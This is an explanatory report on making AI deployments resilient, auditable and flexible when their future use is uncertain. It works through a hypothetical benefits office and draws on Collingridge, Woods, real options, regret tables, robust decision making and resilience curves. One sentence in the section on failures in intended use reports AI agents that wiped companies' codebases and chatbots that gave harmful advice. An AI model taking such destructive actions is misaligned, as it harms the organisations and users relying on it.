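# Designing AI systems for resilience, auditability and flexibility when their future use is uncertain

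## What do resilience, auditability and flexibility mean for an AI system?

Resilience, auditability and flexibility matter when an AI system may outlast the circumstances its designers built it for. A system is resilient if people still get what they need when something goes badly wrong, and auditable if an outsider can check what the operator says about it. The less money and time it takes to change the system later, the more flexible it is. Most of these ideas are older than today's AI. Safety researchers and scholars of technology policy developed them by studying hospitals, power stations and space missions, and they do not all use the words in the same way.

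### From the model to the service

A hypothetical public office decides applications for benefits using an AI system called the benefits assistant. The assistant reads each application, drafts a decision and writes to the case file through software tools. An outside company supplies the model, the trained network that produces the text. The assistant handles 1,000 cases a working day, while staff alone can handle 300. The office must give every applicant a decision within five working days.

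"The AI" can mean just the model, but the AI system also includes the instructions the model receives, the tools, the data, the safeguards and the people who operate it all. If a technician changes the tool that looks up income so that it returns monthly instead of yearly figures, the system's decisions will be wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

Documentation often covers the model and little else. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) considers how an auditor could check an operator's claim that the agent in use (an AI system that acts through tools) is the one the operator documented. The auditor would need records from actual runs, with identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as an approval step, and all of these would have to match the versions in force. Zhao points out that a current draft on documentation from the US National Institute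 of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work.

The service applicants depend on is a correct decision that arrives in time. A member of staff can provide it by deciding a case by hand, so the office can still provide the service to 300 people a day if the model is unavailable. The service fails if the decisions are bad, even when the model is running.

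The deployment path is the sequence of uses, users, suppliers, versions and rules that a system goes through after release. The assistant might start with housing support, expand to disability benefits in its second year, move to a new model when the supplier retires the old one, and then come under a new law on appeals. Even if the office tests the assistant thoroughly on the first day, it will have tested only the start of that path.

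### What each property would demand

Reliability is the narrowest requirement. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the agency is now revising, follows an international standard in defining it as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. For the assistant, the conditions might be that applications are ordinary and use the current forms, and that the supplier's model is online. A reliable assistant processes its 1,000 cases every day that these conditions hold.

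Robustness adds the requirement that the assistant keep performing throughout a range of disturbances that the office specifies, such as blurred scans, unusually long applications and a slow income database. NIST's definition is broader and includes uses that nobody anticipated. The narrower sense is more useful to a designer because people can test the assistant against a specified range.

Resilience matters when something happens that the assistant cannot withstand. Its ability to cope with blurred scans does not help if the supplier goes bankrupt overnight. The office must then keep the service acceptable by some other means, or restore it in time. If applications keep arriving at 1,000 a day, staff working without the assistant leave 700 of them undecided each day. After five working days 3,500 people are waiting, which is nearly twelve days' work for the staff even if nobody else applies.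 The office should decide beforehand the greatest disruption it is willing to accept, which is called its impact tolerance.

People use "resilience" to mean several things, which causes confusion. David Woods (2015), a systems engineer at Ohio State University, sorted the technical uses into four: rebounding from a shock, being robust, stretching to handle surprises beyond the system's limits, and staying able to adapt over long periods. Official definitions tend to mix these. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) combines NIST's various definitions into one that covers preparing for disruption, keeping essential operations going, even in a degraded state, and recovering fully in a time that suits the mission. Because of that last condition, resilience depends partly on what the system is used for. An assistant that takes three weeks to recover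 is too slow for someone who needs a decision in five days.

Auditability depends on evidence that outsiders can obtain and have reason to trust. Suppose the office states that a caseworker approves every refusal. Under Zhao's definition, the statement is auditable only if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to check the statement and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" leaves these unspecified, so it can't be audited whatever the logs contain. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five questions for an auditor: what the agent did, under what circumstances, whether it followed the policy, who is accountable for its actions, and whether the records are reliable enough to use.

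*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes the system's workings understandable to people. Transparency and explainability both help an auditor, but an auditor could establish that caseworkers approved every refusal in March without an explanation of how the model arrived at its drafts.

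Flexibility is the ability to change the assistant's use, parts or rules later at acceptable cost and delay. The office has very little flexibility if it must spend nine months rewriting every instruction and retesting every tool to replace the model. Designers can build in some flexibility by creating real options, which are rights to make a change later without an obligation to do so.

### How the properties come apart

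An assistant can have some of these properties and badly lack others. Suppose the office has spent two years fitting its instructions and tools to one supplier's model. The decisions are accurate, the documentation is complete, and every audit goes well. If the supplier then triples its price, the office pays, because accuracy, documentation and good audits don't make the model easier to replace.

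The opposite case is harder to notice. Eigner and colleagues describe how models degrade because the world their data comes from keeps changing, an effect known as concept drift. For example, more applicants might begin to live on irregular income from several small jobs, which the assistant handles poorly. It still processes 1,000 cases a day and answers promptly, so it looks healthy to anyone watching speed and availability. A high score on the original test does not rule out this silent degradation, because the usual measures cover performance on the test data and not over time, as Eigner and colleagues note.

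NIST lists other undesirable combinations, including systems that are accurate but opaque and systems that are secure and transparent but inaccurate. The properties can also conflict. An office that changes models every month is flexible, but each change leaves its documentation out of date until someone revises it. An office that measures only accuracy and uptime will learn something about reliability but little about the other properties.

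### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Flexibility is easiest to build in at the start, before anyone knows what it will be needed for. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

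In the assistant's first month, the office could drop it within a week, but has seen only a handful of wrong refusals, with no pattern in them. Two years later, a review finds that the assistant has been refusing self-employed applicants who qualify. The office now has good evidence of a problem, but dropping the assistant is harder because the experienced caseworkers have moved to other jobs and two other departments run software that reads the assistant's output.

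Collingridge thought error was unavoidable and did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem, so he looked for ways to make mistakes easier to bear. One was to keep options open, so that society does not rely on a single technology. For the office, that could mean a second supplier, or enough trained staff to decide cases by hand. Another was to make performance insensitive to error, which means that people can find and correct a mistaken choice quickly, and that its results are only slightly worse than those of the right choice. An assistant that drafts refusals for a caseworker to review is less sensitive to error than one that stops payments by itself.

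Collingridge also wanted technologies to be controllable, which he measured by the control cost of a decision, meaning the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since the office then loses less if it has to abandon them. By that reasoning, a short contract is better than a large purchase of specialised hardware, even at a somewhat higher price per case. A further remedy is to manage entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes harder to change as it becomes established. The office might keep a list of every other system that relies on the assistant's output and question each addition. All of these measures involve a trade-off, which Genus and Stirling describe as one between flexible decisions and the economies of scale that inflexible technology offers.

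Genus and Stirling's main complaint is about what happened to these ideas afterwards. Writers on responsible innovation, a movement in research policy that tries to bring public values into new technology early, cite the dilemma often. They usually reduce the answer to watching for errors and keeping technologies easy to correct. Genus and Stirling list several things that dropped out:

- The "hedging circle". Energy planners assumed generous growth in demand, built large power stations just in case, and then saw consumption rise to meet the supply. An office could do something similar by buying more capacity than it needs and routing new kinds of case through the assistant to use it up.
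- The dogmatism of experts, who in Collingridge's view tend towards optimism about the technologies that large organisations commission them to assess.
- Competition, when rivals all refine the same design and nobody explores another.
- Scale. Collingridge studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and found that long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure made mistakes slow and expensive to undo.

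They also think later writers neglected accountability. Collingridge wanted to judge a technology less by forecasts of its effects than by qualities people can inspect now, such as openness and reversibility. He also wanted people who usually have no say to take part in small, revisable decisions.

Genus and Stirling observe that he never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them influence against powerful interests. They add that small steps are poorly suited to problems, such as climate change, that seem to require large and rapid ones. For a benefits office, the first criticism looks more serious, because a wrongly refused applicant may well notice the fault before any manager does but has no part in negotiating the supplier's contract. Other critics find the split between "early" and "late" too simple, because a technology and its social setting keep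 shaping each other. That seems a fair point about software that changes every few months. The office will have many chances between the first month and full entrenchment to act on what it has learned.

### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

Reversing a bad decision takes weeks or months, but an office also has to cope with unforeseen events on the day they happen. For this, Woods's work is more useful. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) starts from the fact that every system has finite resources and can therefore handle only a limited range of events. At the edge of that range is a boundary zone where the system's behaviour changes. A brittle system collapses quickly once events push it across this boundary. Graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, is the ability to stretch past the boundary by bringing in new resources, responses,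 working relationships and priorities, as emergency departments do after a mass-casualty event.

For Woods, the main thing to monitor is saturation, or how much of the capacity to respond is already in use. The office's plan may assume that staff can decide 300 cases a day. If half of those staff are working for another department when the supplier fails, the rest can decide only about 150, and the office would have almost no spare capacity for a second surprise that week.

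Woods describes three ways such systems break down. A system may run out of responses as problems build up faster than people can deal with them. Groups may work at cross-purposes. For example, technicians might switch the office to a backup model while caseworkers, unaware of the change, decide the same applications by hand. Or an organisation may stick to an approach that has stopped working, as when managers still rely on last year's error rate.

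Making a system robust does not protect it against every surprise and may make some surprises more damaging. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) draws on work by the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle on systems tuned for high performance. Such systems withstand the disturbances their designers planned for but are fragile to others, and as their average performance improves, large collapses make up a greater share of their failures. According to Woods, people keep disasters from being more common by noticing when the plan no longer fits and working around it, often so smoothly that managers at a distance never learn there was a problem. Those managers may then cut the slack that made the workarounds possible. The title calls resilience a verb because it consists of things people are ready to do, and they have to be ready before the surprise happens.

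The evidence is mostly case studies from hospitals, space mission control and the teams that keep large websites running. They show convincingly that people stretch systems in this way, but not how many spare caseworkers an office should employ. Woods also called catching trouble this way a fundamentally human capability, but cases from before 2018 can't show how much of it AI agents might now take on.

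Resilience can also conflict with auditability. Woods warns that pressure to follow the rules to the letter removes the initiative people need in a crisis. Yet a caseworker who improvises may keep making decisions but leave no record of how she made them. In a benefits office, staff can reasonably change who handles a case and in what order, but the law doesn't let them change who qualifies.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

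How an office should prepare depends partly on whether it faces risk or uncertainty, a classic distinction drawn by the economist Frank Knight in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. Under uncertainty they do not know this, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. The assistant's errors on blurred scans are a risk, because at 1,000 cases a day the office soon has thousands of applications from which to estimate an error rate. The office faces uncertainty about whether the supplier will still offer this model in three years and what a future government will do to the benefit rules.

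Knight accepted that people often put odds on unique events, and held that someone facing a single isolated case will treat a guess much like a measured probability. An official can estimate a 20% chance that the supplier withdraws, but an equally well-informed colleague may estimate 2%, and there is no run of similar cases to show which of them is closer.

Deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's category. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the US policy research institute RAND, defines it as existing when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a situation relate to each other, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. It therefore includes disputes about values, which more data cannot settle. For example, a finance ministry and a claimants' group may accept the same error figures, but the ministry may care most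 about speed and the group about wrongful refusals.

RAND warns that planners who ignore such uncertainty risk overconfidence and policies that are brittle to surprise. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) goes further and argues that, in these conditions, methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. The office can still use probabilities where it has them. It can measure the scan errors and budget for them in the ordinary way. It cannot estimate the supplier's future like this, and a precise-looking figure in the plan would make that harder to see.

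## Which futures should designers prepare for when they cannot predict them?

An office that cannot estimate how likely its supplier is to disappear can still work out what would happen if the supplier did. That question is more useful to a designer because the answer depends mostly on the office's own design, which its staff can inspect and change. Assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War, starts with the same kind of question. Planners write down the plan, identify the assumptions that would make it fail if they were wrong, and ask which of those could prove wrong during the plan's lifetime.

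The office's plan for the benefits assistant rests on at least five assumptions: that the office can reach the model, that the model is the one it tested, that people use the assistant for its intended job, that the rules stay the same, and that attackers can do no more than they could on the first day. Events since the start of 2025 show how each assumption can fail.

### Five kinds of departure

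Customers can lose access to a model even when nothing is wrong with their own systems, as happened when two of Anthropic's Claude models were suspended in June 2026.

A changed model is harder to notice because its name may stay the same. In April 2025 it emerged that Meta had entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Meta had tuned this version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the one the public could use, so an office that picked the model for its ranking would have installed a different version from the one ranked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as a reason for more independent testing.

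Moving to a different host can have a similar effect. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares such hosts on price, speed, the length of text they accept and the errors they return, but cautions that its results do not prove the hosts' answers are equally good.

People tend to find new uses for AI systems gradually. In a mild example, Sarma and colleagues at RAND experimented with having general-purpose models do most of the drafting of their report, while people directed, checked and revised the text. In the benefits office, a caseworker might start asking the assistant to explain to refused applicants how to appeal. The assistant may do this well, but the office has only tested it on drafting decisions.

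Rules can be repealed as well as introduced. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set US federal policy on AI, in 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in 2025. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, includes the repeal in a chain of events that could end with no authority acting on visible harm. A company that had organised its safety reporting around the order would have had to decide whether to continue that reporting without it.

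Many failures occur even when an AI system is used as intended. Recent failures listed by RAND include AI agents that wiped companies' codebases and chatbots that gave users harmful advice, and both can happen during normal use.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A new attack can come through software other than the model. PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, quite possibly including the one where people apply for benefits. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two decades-old flaws that let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that turning the flaws into a working attack took a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could manage, and that frontier AI models had made it much easier.

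One of the flaws occurs when PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data. PHP jumps straight to its clean-up routine, which treats the half-built data as complete. An attacker who sends a request with the right contents can use this to take over. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the maintainers had known of the problem for two years. They had not thought it urgent, and had debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

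The developers released the fixes a day earlier than planned because the technical details had leaked and a working attack tool had appeared online, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. Attacks followed within hours. Changing a website's own code did not help, because the flaws were in the software underneath it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to consider taking a system offline if they could not fix it at once, and some government, healthcare and education sites in Europe shut temporarily, as TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* notes, citing Reuters. Many owners had no easy fix, since 73% of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supported. The security team published minimal repairs for some of those versions, but none for PHP 7.3 or earlier.

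Nobody in the benefits office could have forecast this in 2025. Decades without a known attack of this kind would have wrongly suggested that the risk was small. But the office could easily have listed a more general future, in which some component it did not write turns out to be unsafe and has to go offline for two days. To be ready for that, it needs to know which software it runs, including the versions, and have another way to take applications, such as paper forms.

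Staff who can decide cases by hand would also help if the supplier cut off the model. A departure from what designers expected can have many different causes, but many of them leave an office in much the same position, so it makes sense to prepare for that position and worry less about the cause.

### What a later choice is worth

Preparation usually costs money before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Designers of bridges and buildings have long faced this problem, and real options are one way to put a price on preparation. Portugal's government paid considerably more for steel and construction when it built the bridge across the mouth of the Tagus, so that the bridge could later carry a second deck for trains. Engineers used this option many years later to add the railway.

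In *Real Options by Spreadsheet* (2006), de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang show how to value such an option, using a parking garage loosely based on one at the Bluewater development in England. The owner expects demand for 750 spaces on opening day and for about 750 more after ten years. Each occupied space earns $10,000 a year. Each space costs $2,000 a year to run, occupied or not, and the land costs $3.6 million a year. A level holds 200 cars. The analysts compare designs by net present value, adding up all future income and costs but counting later sums for less, at a discount rate of 12% a year.

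If demand follows the forecast exactly, the best garage design has six levels and is worth $6.24 million. The analysts then ran 2,000 scenarios in which demand varied by up to 50% in either direction and grew unevenly from year to year. The same design was worth only $2.87 million on average.

High and low demand were equally likely, but low demand reduces the garage's value more than high demand raises it, because a full garage can't earn revenue from extra cars. The forecast for year 20 is 1,696 cars, and six levels hold 1,200. If demand that year is 50% above the forecast, revenue stays at $12 million, but if it is 50% below, only 848 cars come and revenue falls to about $8.5 million, while the rent and running costs stay the same. If V(S) is the garage's value in scenario S and E is the average over scenarios, then E[V(S)] is lower than V(E[S]). Planning for the average future therefore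 overstates what a design with fixed capacity is worth.

The flexible design starts with four levels, on footings and columns strong enough to carry more. The extra strength adds 5% to the construction cost, or about $0.7 million out of an initial $14.48 million. The owner adds a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years running. This garage averages $5.12 million. De Neufville and colleagues estimate that it loses $12.62 million near the bottom of the range, compared with $24.68 million for a garage with six fixed levels. It also does slightly better at the top of the range, because the owner can add levels.

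They value the flexibility at $2.25 million, the difference between $5.12 million and $2.87 million. This is slightly too high. Someone who had seen the 2,000 scenarios but could not build stronger columns would choose five levels, which average $2.94 million. Comparing against that design is fairer and gives a gain of $2.18 million. The correction is small here, but a comparison with a naive plan always risks attributing to flexibility a gain that comes only from better arithmetic.

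For the benefits office, the equivalent of strong columns is keeping its instructions, tools and tests separate from any one supplier's model. *Thomson* (2026) describes a system with a similar arrangement, built for training and running models under an organisation's own control. Its management software, isolated test environments and stored files stay where they are when the company that provides the processors changes.

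The office would still lack two things that the garage owner has: a rule for when to use the option, and a way to check the assumed probabilities. Strong columns are useful only if somebody watches demand and decides to build, so the rule about two full years is part of what makes the option valuable. The analysts also assumed the probabilities behind the 2,000 scenarios. A garage owner can check such assumptions against other garages, but the office has no similar way to check how likely it is to lose its supplier.

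### Choosing without odds

Designers can compare designs without probabilities by using regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. Suppose the office could rely on one supplier, keep a second supplier it has tested, or host a model on its own computers. The table gives invented yearly costs, in thousands, with the regret in brackets.

| Design | No change | Supplier lost | Rules changed | Largest regret |
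|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 100 (0) | 400 (230) | 180 (10) | 230 |
| Tested second supplier | 130 (30) | 170 (0) | 190 (20) | 30 |
| Self-hosted model | 200 (100) | 200 (30) | 170 (0) | 100 |

A design's regret in each future is its cost minus the lowest cost in that column. If the supplier is lost, the cheapest design costs 170 and having one supplier costs 400, a regret of 230. Each design is the cheapest in exactly one future, so counting how often each is cheapest produces a tie. The statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the design whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the tested second supplier, which costs at most 30 more than the cheapest design in any future.

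Probabilities are useful again at this point, in a more limited way. If we ignore the change of rules and let p be the chance of losing the supplier in a given year, having one supplier costs 100 + 300p on average and having two costs 130 + 40p. These are equal when 260p = 30, so two suppliers are cheaper once p exceeds about 12%. Two officials who estimate p at 20% and 2% will still disagree about what to buy, but they only need to settle whether p is above or below 12%. If both thought it was somewhere between 15% and 40%, they would both choose to have the second supplier.

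The most serious weakness of regret is that it depends on which futures people put in the table. Without the column for a lost supplier, relying on one supplier becomes the best choice, with a largest regret of 10. The best choice can also change if people add to the original table a future in which a new law forbids the office to send case data to outside companies. If both designs with outside suppliers would then cost 500 and the self-hosted model 200, their largest regrets rise to 300, and self-hosting becomes the best choice, with a largest regret of 100. The people who list the futures may not realise how much they influence the result.

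Of the costs, those for self-hosting are the least certain. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that serving a large conversational assistant would cost about $6 million a year through a commercial supplier and about $200,000 on the operator's own machines. That would reverse the results in the invented table, but the estimate compares a list price with the cost of hardware, and a public office would also have to pay staff to run the machines. *Thomson* reports a much smaller saving, 19.7%, from hosting one open-weight model itself instead of paying another company to do so.

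An office also cannot host every model. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) notes that customers can reach closed models such as Claude Opus only through a vendor's cloud. In July 2026 the leading open-weight model scored 51 on a general index of ability, against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. The office would have to test whether that gap matters for benefits decisions.

Suppose self-hosting cost 50 less in every future. Its largest regret would fall to 50, and that of the tested second supplier would rise from 30 to 70, although nothing about the second supplier had changed. This happens because regret compares each design with the best of the others, so it is worth looking at the costs themselves before trusting the last column.

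### Testing a design against many futures

A small table can hold three futures, but a real deployment can vary in dozens of ways at once, and the dangerous futures may be combinations that nobody would think to write down. Robust decision making uses a computer to search through these combinations. The method grew out of arguments at RAND about how to use models that nobody could validate. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it as a cycle that people repeat until they settle on a strategy.

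For the benefits assistant, the cycle might go like this:

1. The people affected by the decision agree on what counts as success, what the office could do and what it doesn't know. Here success means a decision within five working days. The unknowns include how long an outage lasts and how many staff are free.
2. Analysts build a simple model of the service and run the proposed design through thousands of combinations of these unknowns.
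3. They look for the conditions that separate the runs that fail from the runs that succeed. With all its staff, the office is 700 cases further behind after each day without the assistant. After eight days 5,600 people are waiting, which is 5.6 days' work for the assistant when it returns, so somebody who applies that day gets a late decision. After seven days the queue is 4,900, and the office just meets its deadline. If half the staff are away, six days is already too long.
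4. The office compares ways of dealing with this weakness, including what they cost, and revises the design. With a second supplier that can take over after three days, the queue stops growing at 2,100, however long the original supplier is gone.
5. The analysts run everything again. The remaining failures might be futures in which both suppliers go down together because they rent computers from the same cloud company, or in which a recession doubles the number of applications. A second supplier is no help with the recession if it too can handle only 1,000 cases a day.

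The last step does more than a careful meeting would because it reveals the recession's effect, which was in the data from the start but obscured by outages. The results are still only as good as the model's measure of success, which here is delay, so a replacement model that is fast but often wrong would pass every run. The office would have to add a measure of wrongful refusals to detect that problem.

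In this method, a robust strategy does well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. In an early application in 2000, Robalino and Lempert compared policies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. They tested four policies in 1,611 futures, all consistent with economic data from the previous fifty years. A carbon tax alone did best when climate damage was slight and new technology spread easily. Otherwise, a tax combined with subsidies did best. The combination was only slightly worse than the tax alone in the futures where it wasn't best, but the tax alone could be much worse than the combination in the others.

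They then used a search algorithm to look for futures that would contradict this conclusion and found none. This is a stronger check than most plans get, but it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

There is less evidence that the method leads to better decisions than that it is feasible. Water agencies and development banks have used it, and researchers have tested some of its charts and procedures on people, but its developers say it needs much more evaluation. Many organisations also cannot afford to build a suitable model. A benefits office could probably do the queue calculation above in a spreadsheet, though, and even that would be better than relying on a single forecast.

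### Acting now and switching later

Robust decision making produces a strategy that can withstand many different futures. Adaptive pathways, the method that Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, puts more emphasis on the order of decisions. Planners assume that any policy may stop working at some point. They identify the conditions under which it would, called an adaptation tipping point, and work out what they could switch to then. A pathway is a sequence of such switches, and a map of the pathways resembles a metro map with one-way lines.

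In one worked example, ships cannot sail on a fictional river, the Waas, when the water is low. The aim is to limit closures to about seven days a year. Analysts tested four actions against 30 possible climates and weather histories up to 2100. Switching to medium-sized ships stopped being enough almost at once. Small-scale dredging worked for much longer, but less well if the climate changed a lot. Large-scale dredging and small ships both worked for the whole century but cost more. The preferred plan was to begin with small-scale dredging, measure how often the water runs low, and keep the more drastic measures available. Starting with large-scale dredging would also have met the target, but the planners would have paid for it before they needed it and had less freedom afterwards.

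The benefits office could plan the same way, starting with one supplier and instructions that work with other models. It could then pay for a tested second supplier if the price rises by a quarter or an outage lasts more than two days. If a bill to restrict where case data may go reaches parliament, the office could start preparing to host a model itself. Switching designs also costs money, so the office should count the cost of each switch as well as the yearly cost of each design.

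Timing is the difficult part, because the sign that starts a switch has to come far enough before the tipping point to leave time to prepare the new arrangement. If replacing the model takes nine months and the contract gives the office six months' notice before the supplier retires it, an office that waits for the notice will have no model for three months. To avoid that gap, the office must either react to an earlier sign, such as the release of a successor model, or replace the model faster. But an earlier sign is more likely to be a false alarm, and an office that has prepared twice for a retirement that never came may ignore the third warning.

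*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) concluded that the two methods complement each other. Repeated stress tests show where a plan breaks, which is where a pathway needs to switch to another action.

### Attempts to use these ideas for AI

Writers on AI policy have begun to recommend this kind of planning, mostly for governments and the companies that build the most capable models. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies should not base their governance on a single forecast of progress to 2030. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view from reviewing forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They advise planners to focus on plausible, high-impact futures that people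 have not adequately prepared for, rather than debate exact probabilities.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explicitly recommends robust decision making. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have policies to tighten safeguards when their own tests produce certain results. Mengesha objects that these triggers are internal to each organisation and deal with one type of hazard at a time. In a crisis that spanned organisations and hazard types, each organisation would have to guess what the others would do.

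Mengesha proposes a public register of scenarios as a remedy. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in each scenario, what would make them act and what resources they had set aside. They might also put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act. A benefits office could use the register to find out, for example, whether its supplier planned to cut off some customers before others. However, Mengesha does not test any policy in a model of many futures.

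*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests a less technical method. It asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and predicts that the attempt will expose problems in many proposals. Unlike a simulation, a story requires the writer to say who does what, and in which order. But it covers only one path, and the person who wrote the policy is likely to choose a favourable one. For an office with no modellers, a few such stories written by the people most sceptical of the plan would be an inexpensive way to start.

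Opinions differ somewhat on triggers. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to set clear conditions for reassessing their plans, but are wary of trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People struggled to define the thresholds in advance and disagreed about what they meant once AI had crossed them.

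It seems right for a trigger to start a review when the question requires judgement, such as whether the assistant is now good enough to handle appeals. The case for a review is weaker when the trigger is a plain operational fact. If the model has not answered for an hour, the office gains little from meeting to decide whether to use the backup.

### Paying for options nobody uses

In the invented table, the tested second supplier costs 30,000 a year more than relying on one supplier if nothing goes wrong. After five years without trouble, the office has spent 150,000 on a supplier it never used. Like fire insurance, a second supplier can be worth paying for even if it is never used, but a new manager looking for savings will notice the expense. The option also loses its value without maintenance. The second supplier will change its models too, so part of the 30,000 has to pay for retesting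 them.

Mengesha explains that organisations tend to provide too little of this protection because the burden falls on whoever has to slow down or keep spare capacity, while the benefits are spread over many other people. He is writing about AI companies, but a benefits office has a similar problem. It pays for the second supplier out of its own budget, while most of the harm from a long outage falls on applicants waiting for money.

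Designers can also prepare for too much. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can defend almost any precaution by citing a terrible enough outcome, and that money spent this way can't go to present problems. An office that paid for a second supplier, a self-hosted model and a full reserve of caseworkers would be ready for nearly everything on its list, but might have little reason left to use the assistant. The regret table gives the office a rough way to decide when to stop. Once the largest remaining regret is smaller than the yearly cost of removing it, another option is hard to justify, unless the regret is of a kind the table leaves out, such as a family losing its home while it waits for a decision.

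## How can a resilience requirement be written so that it can be tested?

"The benefits assistant shall be resilient" is useless as a requirement because no test result could show that the office had failed to meet it. An office that pays 30,000 a year for a second supplier needs a requirement that states what is measured, how far the measure may fall, how quickly it must recover, and after what sort of event. Engineers have ways to write such requirements for buildings, networks and vehicles, but these methods need some changes to suit a service that can keep running while its answers get worse.

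### The resilience curve

Engineers often begin with a graph of service quality over time, the resilience curve. Let Q(t) be the quality at time t, where 1 is normal and 0 is a complete stop. When something goes wrong, the line drops, stays low for a while and climbs back. In 2003, earthquake engineers led by Michel Bruneau proposed measuring the damage by the area between the line and its normal level:

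loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt, from the start of the disruption to full recovery

If time is measured in days, the area is measured in quality-days. *On Representing Resilience Requirements of Microservice Architecture Systems* (2019) uses Bruneau's model to set goals for software built from many small services. These goals cover how far quality falls and how long it takes to recover, as well as the area.

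The area is a convenient measure, but very different failures can have the same area. Suppose quality falls from 1 to 0.6 and recovers in a straight line over ten days. The loss is a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.4 × 10, or 2 quality-days. A complete two-day outage also loses 2 quality-days.

Whether this matters depends on what Q measures. If Q is the share of each day's 1,000 applications that the office decides, both failures leave a queue of 2,000, and applicants wait about two days longer than usual. If Q is the share that the office decides correctly, the slow recovery could produce 2,000 wrong decisions, while the two-day stop would only make 2,000 people wait. A limit of 2 quality-days would allow either failure.

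Another measure divides the area under the service's actual curve by the area under the curve expected without the disruption. If the period runs from the start of the disruption to full recovery, the slow recovery scores 0.8 and the two-day stop scores 0, but over the same ten days both score 0.8. An office that uses this ratio should fix the period in advance so that whoever writes the incident report can't choose the one that gives the higher score.

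It can also be hard to tell when a disruption ends. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, note that marking the stages of a curve by hand is hard to reproduce. They instead trained four types of classifier to identify the stages, using simulated breakdowns of wireless networks. On a score that combines missed and false detections, all four exceeded 97% for normal operation and for disruption, but the best reached only 74% for recovery. When the classifiers missed a moment of recovery, they usually classified it as continuing disruption.

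Strzoda and colleagues also tried the classifiers on a simulated airport in bad weather, using a measure that would suit the benefits office. They measured performance by the number of aircraft waiting, so it stayed low after the weather cleared until the airport had worked through its backlog. After three days without the assistant, the office has 2,100 applications waiting. When the assistant returns, it decides 1,000 cases a day, and a graph of daily decisions would show a full recovery. But 1,000 new applications also arrive each day, so the queue stays at 2,100 until somebody decides extra cases by hand. Until then, the office could meet its deadline through another outage of at most four days, rather than seven.

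### Recovering in time and staying recovered

A requirement can also set time limits directly. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this for software-controlled machines such as drones and self-driving cars. They point out that designers can't sensibly require a car never to leave its lane, because another vehicle may force it out. Designers can instead require the car to return to its lane quickly and then stay there.

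They write this in signal temporal logic (the STL of the title), a notation for statements about how measurements change over time. For any condition φ, a recovery limit α and a minimum duration β, the requirement is:

R(φ) = ¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "always". In words, φ is false until some moment no later than α, and from that moment it stays true for at least β. Chen and colleagues call the two parts recoverability and durability. They score a recovery with a pair of margins:

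(α − time taken to recover, time the recovery lasted − β)

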